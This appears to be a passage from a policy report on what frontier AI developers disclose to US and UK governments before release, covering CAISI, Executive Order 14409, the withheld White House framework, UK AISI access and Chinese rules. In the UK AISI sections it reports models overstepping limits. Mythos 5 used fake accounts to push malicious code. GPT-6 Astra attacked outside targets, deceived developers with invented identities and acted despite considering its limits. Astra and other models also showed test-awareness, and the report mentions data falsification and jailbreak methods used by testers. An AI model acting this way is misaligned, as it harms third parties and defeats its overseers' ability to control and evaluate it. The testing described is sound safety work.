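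## What developers give the US government before release

Some developers let US officials test a new model before its release, whereas auditors mostly see documents, data and staff. The testing takes place under two voluntary arrangements. The first is a set of agreements that companies have signed with CAISI since 2024. The second is a framework that the White House finished in August 2026 under an executive order that gives a leading role to the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence agency. CAISI used to publish some of its results, but almost everything outsiders know about the framework comes from unnamed sources, brief official remarks and an index listing documents that the government refuses to release.

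### From compulsory reporting to agreements

For about a year, the largest developers had a legal duty to report to the government. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023 under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president wide powers over industry. Companies developing models that needed more than 10^26 computing operations to train had to report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and the results of adversarial tests. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

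Unlike an agreement to test a nearly finished model, the duty applied to companies that would have preferred to disclose nothing, and it covered training runs that had not yet produced a model.

CAISI's predecessor announced its first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. Both companies would give it access to major new models before and after release. In return, it planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer.

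Three more companies, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, joined on 5 May 2026, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the Trump administration's priorities. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. The agreements also cover models already in public use, so the total may include tests of those and does not show how many evaluations took place before release.

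### How a model passes through CAISI

The announcement summarises the main steps in the agreements but does not reproduce the full text. Developers frequently give the government versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, so that refusals do not lower the test scores. The government may therefore be using a more dangerous version than any customer will get. The Congressional Research Service also warns that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers.

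CAISI then tests for abilities relevant to national security. The Commerce Department has told it to focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists that CAISI convenes. A company that signs with CAISI should therefore expect people from several agencies to see its model or the results.

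The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. This is most useful for weapons risks, where officials may know which advice would really help an attacker but cannot put that knowledge in an unclassified test. But even the company may not be able to read all the questions its model answered.

The last step is feedback, and the best-documented case concerns ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. OpenAI described the work in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). According to a summary of that account, *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws and built an attack that got past the product's protections about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI says its work also led to concrete security improvements at Anthropic.

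These cases show that government testing can make a product safer quickly. They are also the kind likely to be published, because both parties look good when a tester finds a flaw and the company repairs it overnight, and a company has little reason to describe advice it rejected. A security flaw in a product is also easier to fix than a dangerous ability in the underlying model, and none of the published cases shows what happens when officials find such an ability.

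The public used to receive some of the results directly, most fully in December 2024, when the American and British institutes published NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. OpenAI had given both institutes access to the model before release. The publication gave an overview of their joint tests, some findings from each area and a link to a longer technical report. Readers could compare the findings with OpenAI's own system card.

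### What Executive Order 14409 provides

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Most of the order concerns the government's own cyber defences, but Section 3, which has three parts, covers access to models.

The first part tells agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and to set the level at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The director of the NSA decides whether a model has reached that level, and must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology assistant, the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA, and others from the Department of War as appropriate. Agencies decide when it is "appropriate" to share their assessments with developers and researchers.

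The second part calls for a voluntary framework under which a developer could do three things:

- ask the government whether a model still in development is a covered frontier model
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- help the government choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure such as power and banking

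Under the order, the 30 days end when the model is released to trusted partners, although news reports often describe them as a period before public release. If a company planned to give a model to selected banks on 1 September, the government's window would open no earlier than 2 August. The public might get the model weeks after the banks. The 30 days are also a maximum, so a company that gave officials two days would still comply with the order.

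Government access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. These requirements protect the developer and would presumably limit which officials can use the model, what they can use it for and whom they can tell, but the order leaves the details to the framework. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a company whose secrets leaked would have to rely on another law or a contract.

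In the third part, Trump wrote that the section should not be read as authorizing any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The White House repeated the point in a social media post that PBS quotes: "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models".

Section 3 is narrower than CAISI's work because only cyber ability can make a model a covered frontier model. A model that was excellent at helping someone make a pathogen but mediocre at hacking would fall outside the definition, however worrying officials found it. CAISI could still test such a model under its own agreements, though the order never mentions CAISI by name. The order puts the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge and gives NIST a consulting role.

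The ban on licensing also limits only what officials may do under section 3. Elsewhere the order preserves agencies' powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department soon used one of them against Anthropic. According to an administration official cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 12 June, another company had claimed it could bypass the safeguards on Anthropic's Mythos model, and officials asked Anthropic to pause the release of its latest models. When that request failed, the department sent a letter requiring a licence to export the models or transfer them within the United States.

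That account comes from only one side of the dispute, but it affects how voluntary submission is in practice. A developer can decline to submit a model without violating the order, but it has to consider how the government might use its export powers if officials are alarmed by a model they have not tested. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress examine how actions like this affect companies' willingness to comply.

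### The cut from 90 days to 30

An earlier version of the order, which Trump was due to sign on 21 May, had a window three times as long. The White House cancelled the signing ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some company executives were already flying to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) traces the cancellation to a call from David Sacks, who had recently left his post as the president's AI adviser. Sacks reportedly passed on the industry's worry that a voluntary review could become a licensing requirement and slow American companies down.

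Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed the leaked draft, which already contained the classified benchmark, the NSA's role, the confidentiality terms and the clause against licensing in almost the same words as the final order. Pompilio (2026) also calls the two texts nearly identical in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*. LaCasse explains in *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity* that the one significant change was the cut from 90 days to 30.

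A shorter window costs developers less. A company that waits for a review releases its model later than a competitor that does not, and three months is a long delay when a new generation of models appears several times a year. It also reduces the number of models that testers have to handle at once. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a recent three-month period in which companies released six models. If all six had used the full window, the number under review at any time would have averaged:

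2 models a month × 3 months = 6 models, with a 90-day window

2 models a month × 1 month = 2 models, with a 30-day window

The same number of models arrives each month in both cases, so testers have to finish each one three times as fast. A fixed cyber benchmark may fit comfortably within 30 days, but an open-ended investigation may take longer. METR needed eleven weeks at Anthropic to study a single question. The Congressional Research Service says possible gaps in the order include a review too short to identify the risks, developers that decline to take part, and a definition of covered models that is too narrow.

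### What is in the August framework

The White House said on 3 August that it had met its deadline for the framework, but did not say what it contained or when companies would begin to use it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials went through the document with a larger group of companies but did not let anyone scan or photograph it. On 9 September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that companies were relying largely on memory for what they had been asked to do.

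Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 4 August, is the main account of the framework's contents and draws on several people briefed on the meetings. They described a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. One of Axios' later sources paraphrased the government's approach as telling companies "you know what I mean".

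This description does not obviously match the order, which uses a classified cyber test to decide whether a model qualifies. Companies may be able to use the loose description to judge when to come forward, with the test then settling the question. But a company that has seen neither the threshold nor a precise definition can't tell in advance whether its next model will qualify, which is the first thing the framework was meant to help it find out.

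The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download, and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, points out that the review will therefore not cover the open models that most worry Washington, which come from Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. A voluntary American process could hardly have compelled those companies to submit anything, but the exclusion also applies to American open models.

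During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. Officials from several agencies would take part. They encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the planned release. A late version better represents what customers will use, but it leaves less time to fix serious problems, and the company may have been using earlier versions internally for months.

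Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the 30 days, but the reported wording does not specify whose employees. Nolan takes this to mean that the developer's own staff would have restricted use of the model while the government examined it. If so, the framework would cover internal deployment, which most disclosure rules have not covered. The phrase might instead refer to government employees, in which case the limit would be an ordinary security precaution.

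By September the framework still had no process for companies to report incidents publicly, although OpenAI's models had recently broken into Hugging Face's systems. Axios' sources did not know how a company should approach the government or who would review its model. A White House official said work with industry to carry out the framework was continuing.

At least two developers have taken part in the government's pre-release process. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had submitted Astra and that the process was "productive". Google took part before it released Gemini 4 Argon. Neither the companies nor the government has to publish the results of a review or disclose that it took place.

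Astra shows how little of this reaches the public. On 1 September, two days before the first customers got the model, OpenAI published *Path to Astra* (2026). It announced that Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety framework. This means that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. *Path to Astra* described OpenAI's tests, its new safeguards and a two-week pause in some training. It did not mention the government's review, so readers could not learn from it whether the NSA agreed with OpenAI's assessment.

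### How public information dried up

The White House's silence about the framework followed two earlier steps that affected CAISI. The Commerce Department's announcement of the May agreements disappeared from its website within a week. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports an error message at the old address on 11 May and a later redirection to CAISI's home page. The removal hid little because the text has survived. In June, people familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that the White House had ordered CAISI to take the announcement down while officials completed the executive order.

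*White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, in the Hindustan Times, also reported a more serious restriction. Officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies put the order into effect. CAISI continued to test models and work with other agencies, so companies could still get its feedback and officials could still read its findings, but the public lost its only regular way to see either.

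Some officials saw the instruction as part of a struggle over who would control testing. They thought the order gave a new group the work that CAISI already did. OpenAI publicly argued for a stronger CAISI with more resources. Companies had practical reasons to prefer CAISI. They had worked with its staff for nearly two years and did not know how cautious the security agencies would be.

If the halt was meant to last only until the framework was ready, it should have ended in August. It was still in place on 8 November, when the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. In August, members of Congress had begun asking about the missing reports.

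### The freedom-of-information suit

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against abuses of executive power, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) names four defendants: the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls. The group also asked for an early court order. According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, it wanted the unclassified material by 30 September.

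In mid-September the two sides agreed on a narrower request. It covered the framework's text, the terms for joining a government clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE, the documents naming trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes. On 30 October the government said it would release nothing despite that agreement, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

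The government had to supply an index describing what it withheld. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the entries, which cover 30 records totalling 60 pages.

| Records withheld | Pages | Date in 2026 | Grounds claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The framework, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | National security, a cybersecurity law, internal deliberation and legal advice |
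| A draft executive order, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | 24 May | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI labs which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | National security, a cybersecurity law, confidential business information |

The index reveals more than the government had said publicly. It shows that the whole framework is seven pages long, so it may not answer the questions companies still had after the August meeting. A document that short probably leaves much to be decided case by case.

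It also shows that officials were already approving trusted partners on 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework. The government said it withheld these messages because the partners came from confidential customer lists submitted to the National Cyber Director's office. The labs presumably submitted those lists. If so, labs have been giving the government their customers' names as well as their models, and officials have been deciding which of those customers could use a covered model early.

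The national security claim is harder to reconcile with what the White House said in the summer, because that exemption applies to classified information. Trump's order requires the benchmark to be classified but does not say the same about the framework. When asked about secrecy on 3 August, a White House official told Axios that officials would not "broadcast" things to everyone just because they were unclassified. The official seemed to mean that the framework was unclassified and that the White House preferred not to publish it. The government may have classified it later, or some passage may have been classified from the beginning, in which case company staff would normally have needed security clearances to read that passage.

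A court could uphold the government's refusal to release the records or order it to release some of them. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the exemptions when it published its summary on 6 November.

### Arguments for and against secrecy

There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. If developers knew the exact tasks, their models could learn the answers in training, by design or by accident, and high scores would then be poor evidence of what the models can do. A hostile government that read the tasks and the threshold would learn which kinds of attack worry the NSA most. Secrecy also means the NSA can build better tests by using security flaws and methods that it already keeps secret.

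Companies have their own secrets to protect, including the abilities of a model that competitors have not seen and the names of the customers who will get it first. A company may also tell officials much more about an embarrassing failure if it trusts them to keep the exchange out of the press. Because the framework is voluntary, a company that fears exposure can decline to take part.

The record before June 2026 weakens the argument that publishing findings makes developers less candid. OpenAI gave the institutes early access to o1 knowing that they published results, and it chose to describe the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. Both OpenAI and Anthropic stayed in the arrangement after selected findings were published. Newer models are more dangerous, so it may be right to publish less, but that is a reason to cut technical detail, not to stop reporting.

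None of these reasons explains why the procedure itself should be secret. Telling a company which office to contact, how long a review lasts or what happens to its model afterwards would not help anyone attack a computer. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington policy group, objected to the secrecy in a post that Nolan quotes: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work."

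More than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish its AI framework, Semafor reported. Public Citizen, a consumer group that usually favours regulation, and the R Street Institute, which usually opposes it, both signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Adam Thierer of R Street called the process a "de facto licensing regime". Supporters of regulation worry that the rules are too weak to protect anyone, and opponents worry that they are stricter than the White House admits. Both groups could check these concerns if the White House published the framework, which is seven pages long.

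Firms that officials did not invite could face a complicated choice about whether to opt in to a process they had not seen, Semafor noted on the day of the August meeting. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that researchers and allied governments were also left uncertain. Nolan found that companies working with open models were unsure whether they could submit them. Some feared that customers would treat a government review as a seal of approval and therefore choose closed models.

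Secrecy also makes errors harder to catch. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside expert to notice a mistake. A benchmark that is too difficult could miss a dangerous model, while one that is too easy could include ordinary models and delay them.

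The choice of trusted partners also gives some businesses an advantage over others. For example, a bank with early access to a model that finds software flaws can repair its systems before criminals get similar tools. Frazier and Rozenshtein warn that this lets officials pick winners and losers, although they supported the order overall. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, written for Protect Democracy, Allen (2026) argues that the administration has a record of punishing and rewarding particular companies and shouldn't get the benefit of the doubt. Without criteria for choosing partners, neither officials nor a rejected company can show whether the decision was fair.

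The Federation's paper proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the benchmark while it stays classified. These centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and Defense Department contracts, and they could assess the tests without depending on money from AI developers. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners. The extra review would take time, which is scarce in a 30-day window, and the centres depend on the same department that contains the NSA. Their review would still be better than none, and publishing the criteria would take little effort.

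### CAISI's budget and independence

CAISI, the obvious body to report publicly on government testing, is small and has lost much of its independence. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press. Each frontier developer can spend far more than that preparing a single model. CAISI therefore has to choose which models and risks to examine, and relies on developers for access and often for technical help.

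It has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 a former Anthropic researcher took the job and left within days, after the White House abruptly asked for their resignation. Some officials attributed this to the administration's quarrel with Anthropic. The next director resigned after a few months. In November the post was still vacant, and the head of NIST was acting director.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's leaders to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political staff could soften or suppress findings that embarrass a favoured company. Others think that a closer connection to the president could bring CAISI more attention and money. Both could happen, but while CAISI publishes nothing, outsiders would be unlikely to notice if staff interfered, because they would have no CAISI findings to compare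 with the companies' own.

The role of government testing has also become less clear. Under the White House Accord of September, companies will hire their own auditors, and Logan Koepke of the non-profit Upturn asked what role this leaves for government testers. One answer is that government testers can use classified knowledge and don't need to win a company's next contract. The public benefits most from these advantages if the testers can disclose what they found.

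### What is known about the material handed over

| Subject | Official documents and named sources | Press reports from unnamed sources | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version of the model | CAISI often gets versions with reduced or no safeguards | Under the framework, officials prefer versions close to release | Whether the framework's reviewers also get versions without safeguards |
| Models covered | The NSA director decides, using a classified cyber test; OpenAI submitted Astra | Closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks; open models excluded | The threshold, and the full list of models submitted |
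| Length of access | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | The same 30 days, often described as before public release | How long officials had with any particular model |
| Other information | Confidential customer lists went to the National Cyber Director's office | No public incident reports required | Whether companies also hand over test results, training details or reports of incidents |
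| Protection of the model | The order requires terms on confidentiality, security, use and nondisclosure; CAISI can test in classified environments | High-security storage, access logs and limits on employees' access | Which officials can use a model, and what happens to it after the review |
| Results | CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 and gives companies feedback | CAISI continued testing after officials told it to stop publishing | What the reviews of Astra and other recent models found, and what companies changed |

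## Sharing with the UK institute and other governments

No British law requires AI developers to show UK AISI their models. Companies voluntarily let the institute test them, and in September 2026 Anthropic launched a powerful model without giving the institute early access. Even so, the public has learned more from UK AISI than from its American counterpart, CAISI, since CAISI stopped publishing its assessments in the summer.

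### Access by agreement

UK AISI makes separate arrangements with each company. It describes its security work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. In December 2025, it agreed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind. Such a memorandum normally records what the two parties intend to do and doesn't let either compel the other. In May 2026, AISI began a partnership with Microsoft that covers tests of high-risk capabilities and safeguards.

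In return, companies get expert testing that can reveal weaknesses before criminals exploit them. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced an automated attack that finds universal jailbreaks (ones that work on many different requests) against the best-defended systems.

What the institute can learn depends on the kind of access a company gives it.

| Access | Example | What testers can learn |
|---|---|---|
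| A model anyone can download | The Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | What any user could do with it |
| An early version | A snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 before release | How it behaves while the developer can still change it |
| A version without safeguards | Claude Mythos 5 in cybersecurity tests | What it could do for someone who got past its protections |
| The model's written reasoning | GPT-6 Astra | Whether it considered the rules before breaking them |
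| The company's monitoring software | Internal monitors at frontier companies | Whether the company would notice bad behaviour |

Testing a company's internal monitors presumably also takes its staff's time, because someone has to set up access and explain how the system works.

Removing safeguards makes a test more informative and more dangerous. *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (Axios, 2026) reports that on 4 August 2026 UK AISI disclosed 19 actions by Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol during its tests. In the worst case, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to accept malicious code. *Anthropic İngiltere’ye kapıyı kapattı*, in the Turkish newspaper Dünya, reports Anthropic's later explanation that the test had deliberately used a version with internet access and no safety restrictions. Ordinary customers do not get that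 version, but nobody had told the model to deceive the developer.

UK AISI had to report a failure of its own testing as well as the model's behaviour. It described new security measures on 1 October and published a study of the model's motives on 23 October. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they detected that they were being tested. This disagreement is public because the institute could publish its own analysis.

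### How UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra

The August incident influenced UK AISI's next major test. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, the institute built an evaluation of supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other programs depend on. OpenAI published the results in Astra's system card.

In each run, Astra faced a difficult cybersecurity challenge that earlier attempts had failed to solve, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated everything that Astra's tools returned, so it could not reach a real network. The testers could read its raw chain of thought. OpenAI does not say how long UK AISI's testing lasted.

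Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when its instructions did not mention the internet. It wrote malicious code for an open-source project, invented identities to deceive developers, and made useful contributions first to win their trust. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%). Much of the protection therefore depended on customers giving clear instructions.

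The written reasoning helped UK AISI interpret these figures. In a subset of runs likely to produce attacks, Astra considered the limits of its task every time and still often went beyond them. It often tried to ask the user for permission (81%), and sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%), in some cases after recognising that they were automated. A tester who saw only the actions might have concluded that Astra had misunderstood the limits.

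Astra also often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it knew that nothing was real, the results are much weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use. UK AISI acknowledged this but pointed out that, in earlier incidents, other companies' models had acted after wrongly deciding that parts of a real environment were fake. UK AISI was still running experiments on this question when OpenAI published the card.

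A second evaluation placed Astra in a simulated AI company. UK AISI found no case of it sabotaging safety research unprompted, and it very rarely refused to help with such research. OpenAI also cites the institute's work as a sign that the length of task Astra can complete without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold, which would leave monitors with less reasoning to read.

UK AISI published its own account on 28 September, 25 days after the card. Its main finding was that Astra carried out this kind of attack in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. OpenAI's summary of the test in the card left out that comparison, the least flattering result, possibly because UK AISI had not finished it by launch day. OpenAI's overview called Astra better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, which could also be true because OpenAI's own tests covered other situations.

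OpenAI made six entries in the card's change log between 9 and 29 September. None of them attributes a change in the model or its safeguards to UK AISI's findings. OpenAI had already tightened its controls after the Hugging Face incident and may have made other changes privately, but there is no public evidence that this evaluation led it to change Astra.

### The September 2026 request

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations on 1 September. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, reports that UK AISI had not tested the model and that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations. American organisations similar to the institute did get access. UK AISI could presumably use the public version, Fable 5.1, but only with the safeguards in place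 that a government tester would most want removed.

On 24 September, Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge reported in Politico that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) summarises their report. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model". Bloomberg described it as a change of policy in a report that Business Standard carried as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

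Neither company explained its position. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Anthropic had said at the launch, however, that it was working with the US government to give more domestic and international partners access. Earlier in September, CBS News had quoted Sam Altman as saying that working closely with the institutes in the US, the UK and elsewhere would become more important.

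A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, but the government played down its effect and said UK AISI still worked closely with Washington and both companies. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, had already acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that it lacked access to Mythos 5.1. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes de Zoete's assurance that the institute could test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps". This was accurate, since the institute had tested Astra, but the assurance did not cover every model.

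The White House then reversed its position, the Telegraph reported on 11 October. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes the reversal to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), American developers could again give UK AISI early access without defying the administration. Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately commented. UK AISI tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release on 9 November, which is consistent with the Telegraph's account. It is unclear whether American agencies still test models first.

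The episode shows how little protection a voluntary arrangement gives the British government. One request from the US government was apparently enough to interrupt access, and a minister had to intervene to restore it. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, had asked Narayan on 4 September whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or the government was considering legal requirements, in the letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). British law could require developers to provide a model, but an American company might then have to choose between breaking that law and defying its own government.

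### Testing second

Suppose a developer has a model ready for testing 14 days before its planned release, and American officials need 10 of them. If both governments start together, the British have 14 days:

Testing at the same time: 14 days

Testing second: 14 − 10 = 4 days

If the American review takes two days longer than planned, the British institute loses half its remaining time unless the company postpones the release. In 2024 the two institutes avoided this problem by testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 jointly.

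Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had only three days with Astra, and fast access to a version with visible reasoning for only two of them. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one test, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because of the short testing period and the model's frequent remarks that it was being tested.

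Short tests can also underestimate what a model can do. In May 2026 UK AISI reported that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview had completed one simulated cyberattack in 6 of 10 attempts and another, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, explains that the institute limited models to 2.5 million tokens on a separate set of tasks to compare them, but had used up to 100 million in experiments. Recent models gained the most from a higher limit. Long runs take time, so a tester with four days may have to choose between trying many tasks and giving the model enough time on a few.

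Testing second also means testing a version closer to the final one, but it leaves the developer less time to act on the results. If American officials kept their findings secret, the British might spend much of their time repeating the same tests.

The American argument for going first has some merit. A model that can find unknown software flaws could endanger American systems if it leaked, especially a version without safeguards. A short head start would give officials time to fix the most serious flaws. But the delay for the British would be easier to justify if the White House limited its length and shared relevant results with them, so that they could use their remaining days for new tests.

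### What other governments receive

Most governments have no pre-release arrangement comparable to the American or British ones, although the law requires some developers to report to the EU AI Office. The information governments share with one another is mainly about testing. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which met in Seoul in July 2026, works on best practice and unsolved problems in measurement. In a joint exercise published in July 2025, its members tested how to evaluate AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats.

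In May 2026 UK AISI also agreed with Australia's AI Safety Institute to work together on evaluation methods and share research findings, and in June Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on advanced AI. These bilateral arrangements can help a smaller institute design better tests, but they do not give it access to unreleased American models, which UK AISI probably could not share without the developer's consent.

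Sharing research with a government does not ensure that it hears promptly about incidents. Australian officials disclosed on 23 September that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal in June, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. It is unclear when OpenAI told them. Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models, which could give the US government information that its allies do not get.

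### Chinese developers and their own authorities

In China, disclosure to the government is partly compulsory. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, a company must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the public a service that could influence public opinion. Officials who inspect a service can also require the company to explain the source, size and type of its training data, how workers labelled it, and how the algorithm works. Most American system cards give less information about training data.

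The assessments focus on what a chatbot might say. A technical standard first issued in 2024 calls for at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, including subversion of the state, discrimination and intellectual property violations. The Interim Measures do not specifically require evaluations of dangerous capabilities. They also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China, which could include a powerful model used only inside the company.

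Further disclosure is formally voluntary, including any by Zhipu.ai under the Seoul commitments. China publishes lists of registered services but not the assessments behind them, so outsiders cannot tell how much a developer has told the authorities about biological or cyber risks.

Foreign governments can learn some of this by testing the models themselves, because many leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights. UK AISI found in 2026 that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The institute didn't need an agreement with either developer to make that comparison, but it could do so only after the models were available for anyone to download.

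## Standard forms and the laws that fix their content

It is hard to compare two system cards. Each company chooses its own subjects and tests, and a subject it leaves out leaves no visible gap. A standard form reduces this problem if it has five features:

- Fixed fields: every developer answers the same questions, so readers can see a blank.
- Defined terms: words such as "incident" have a stated meaning, and a company cannot avoid a question by interpreting it narrowly.
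- Common measures: companies produce their figures with the same test under the same conditions.
- Fixed timing: the disclosure is due on a date or at an event that the company does not choose freely.
- A named recipient: a particular body or group should get the disclosure and can notice if it is missing.

A tax return has numbered boxes, a legal definition of income, amounts in one currency, a deadline, and an authority that notices when the return does not arrive. No AI disclosure scheme has all five. The hardest to supply is a common measure, the equivalent of the single currency. A model's score can depend on the version of the test, as o3's did in virology, so two companies could honestly report a "virology score" and still mislead anyone who compared the scores. STREAM, the checklist for reporting biology and chemistry tests, makes such differences visible but leaves the choice of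 test to the company.

### The OECD questionnaire and technical standards

The most international form comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. In October 2023 the G7 countries published a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI as part of the Hiroshima Process. In February 2025 the OECD launched a questionnaire for companies to report how they follow the code. It covers seven areas: identifying risks, managing risks and security, transparency about models, governance and incidents, labelling AI-generated content, safety research, and wider benefits to society.

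Twenty organisations answered in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Japanese companies such as Fujitsu, NTT and SoftBank. The OECD publishes the answers but does not check them.

Because everyone answers the same questions, a reader can compare two companies' accounts of incident management. However, the answers are mostly free text about the organisation as a whole. One company may describe a procedure and another its principles, and neither has to give a test result for a particular model. The questionnaire is therefore more useful for learning which policies a company has than for judging how dangerous its newest model is.

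The Frontier Model Forum's guidance on biological testing, which sets out three levels of disclosure, is looser still. It recommends what a report should include and who should receive it, but a member can follow it and still produce a report unlike anyone else's.

Technical standards mostly deal with how a company keeps its records. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023, recommends documenting a model's purpose, limits and test results but supplies no form for doing so. NIST has since begun drafting a standard for documenting models and datasets that it intends to pass to standards bodies. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard also from 2023, covers a company's procedures for managing AI, and an auditor can certify that those procedures exist and that staff follow them. A customer could reasonably prefer a certified supplier, but the certificate is not evidence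 about any one model.

### Cards for software and cards for officials

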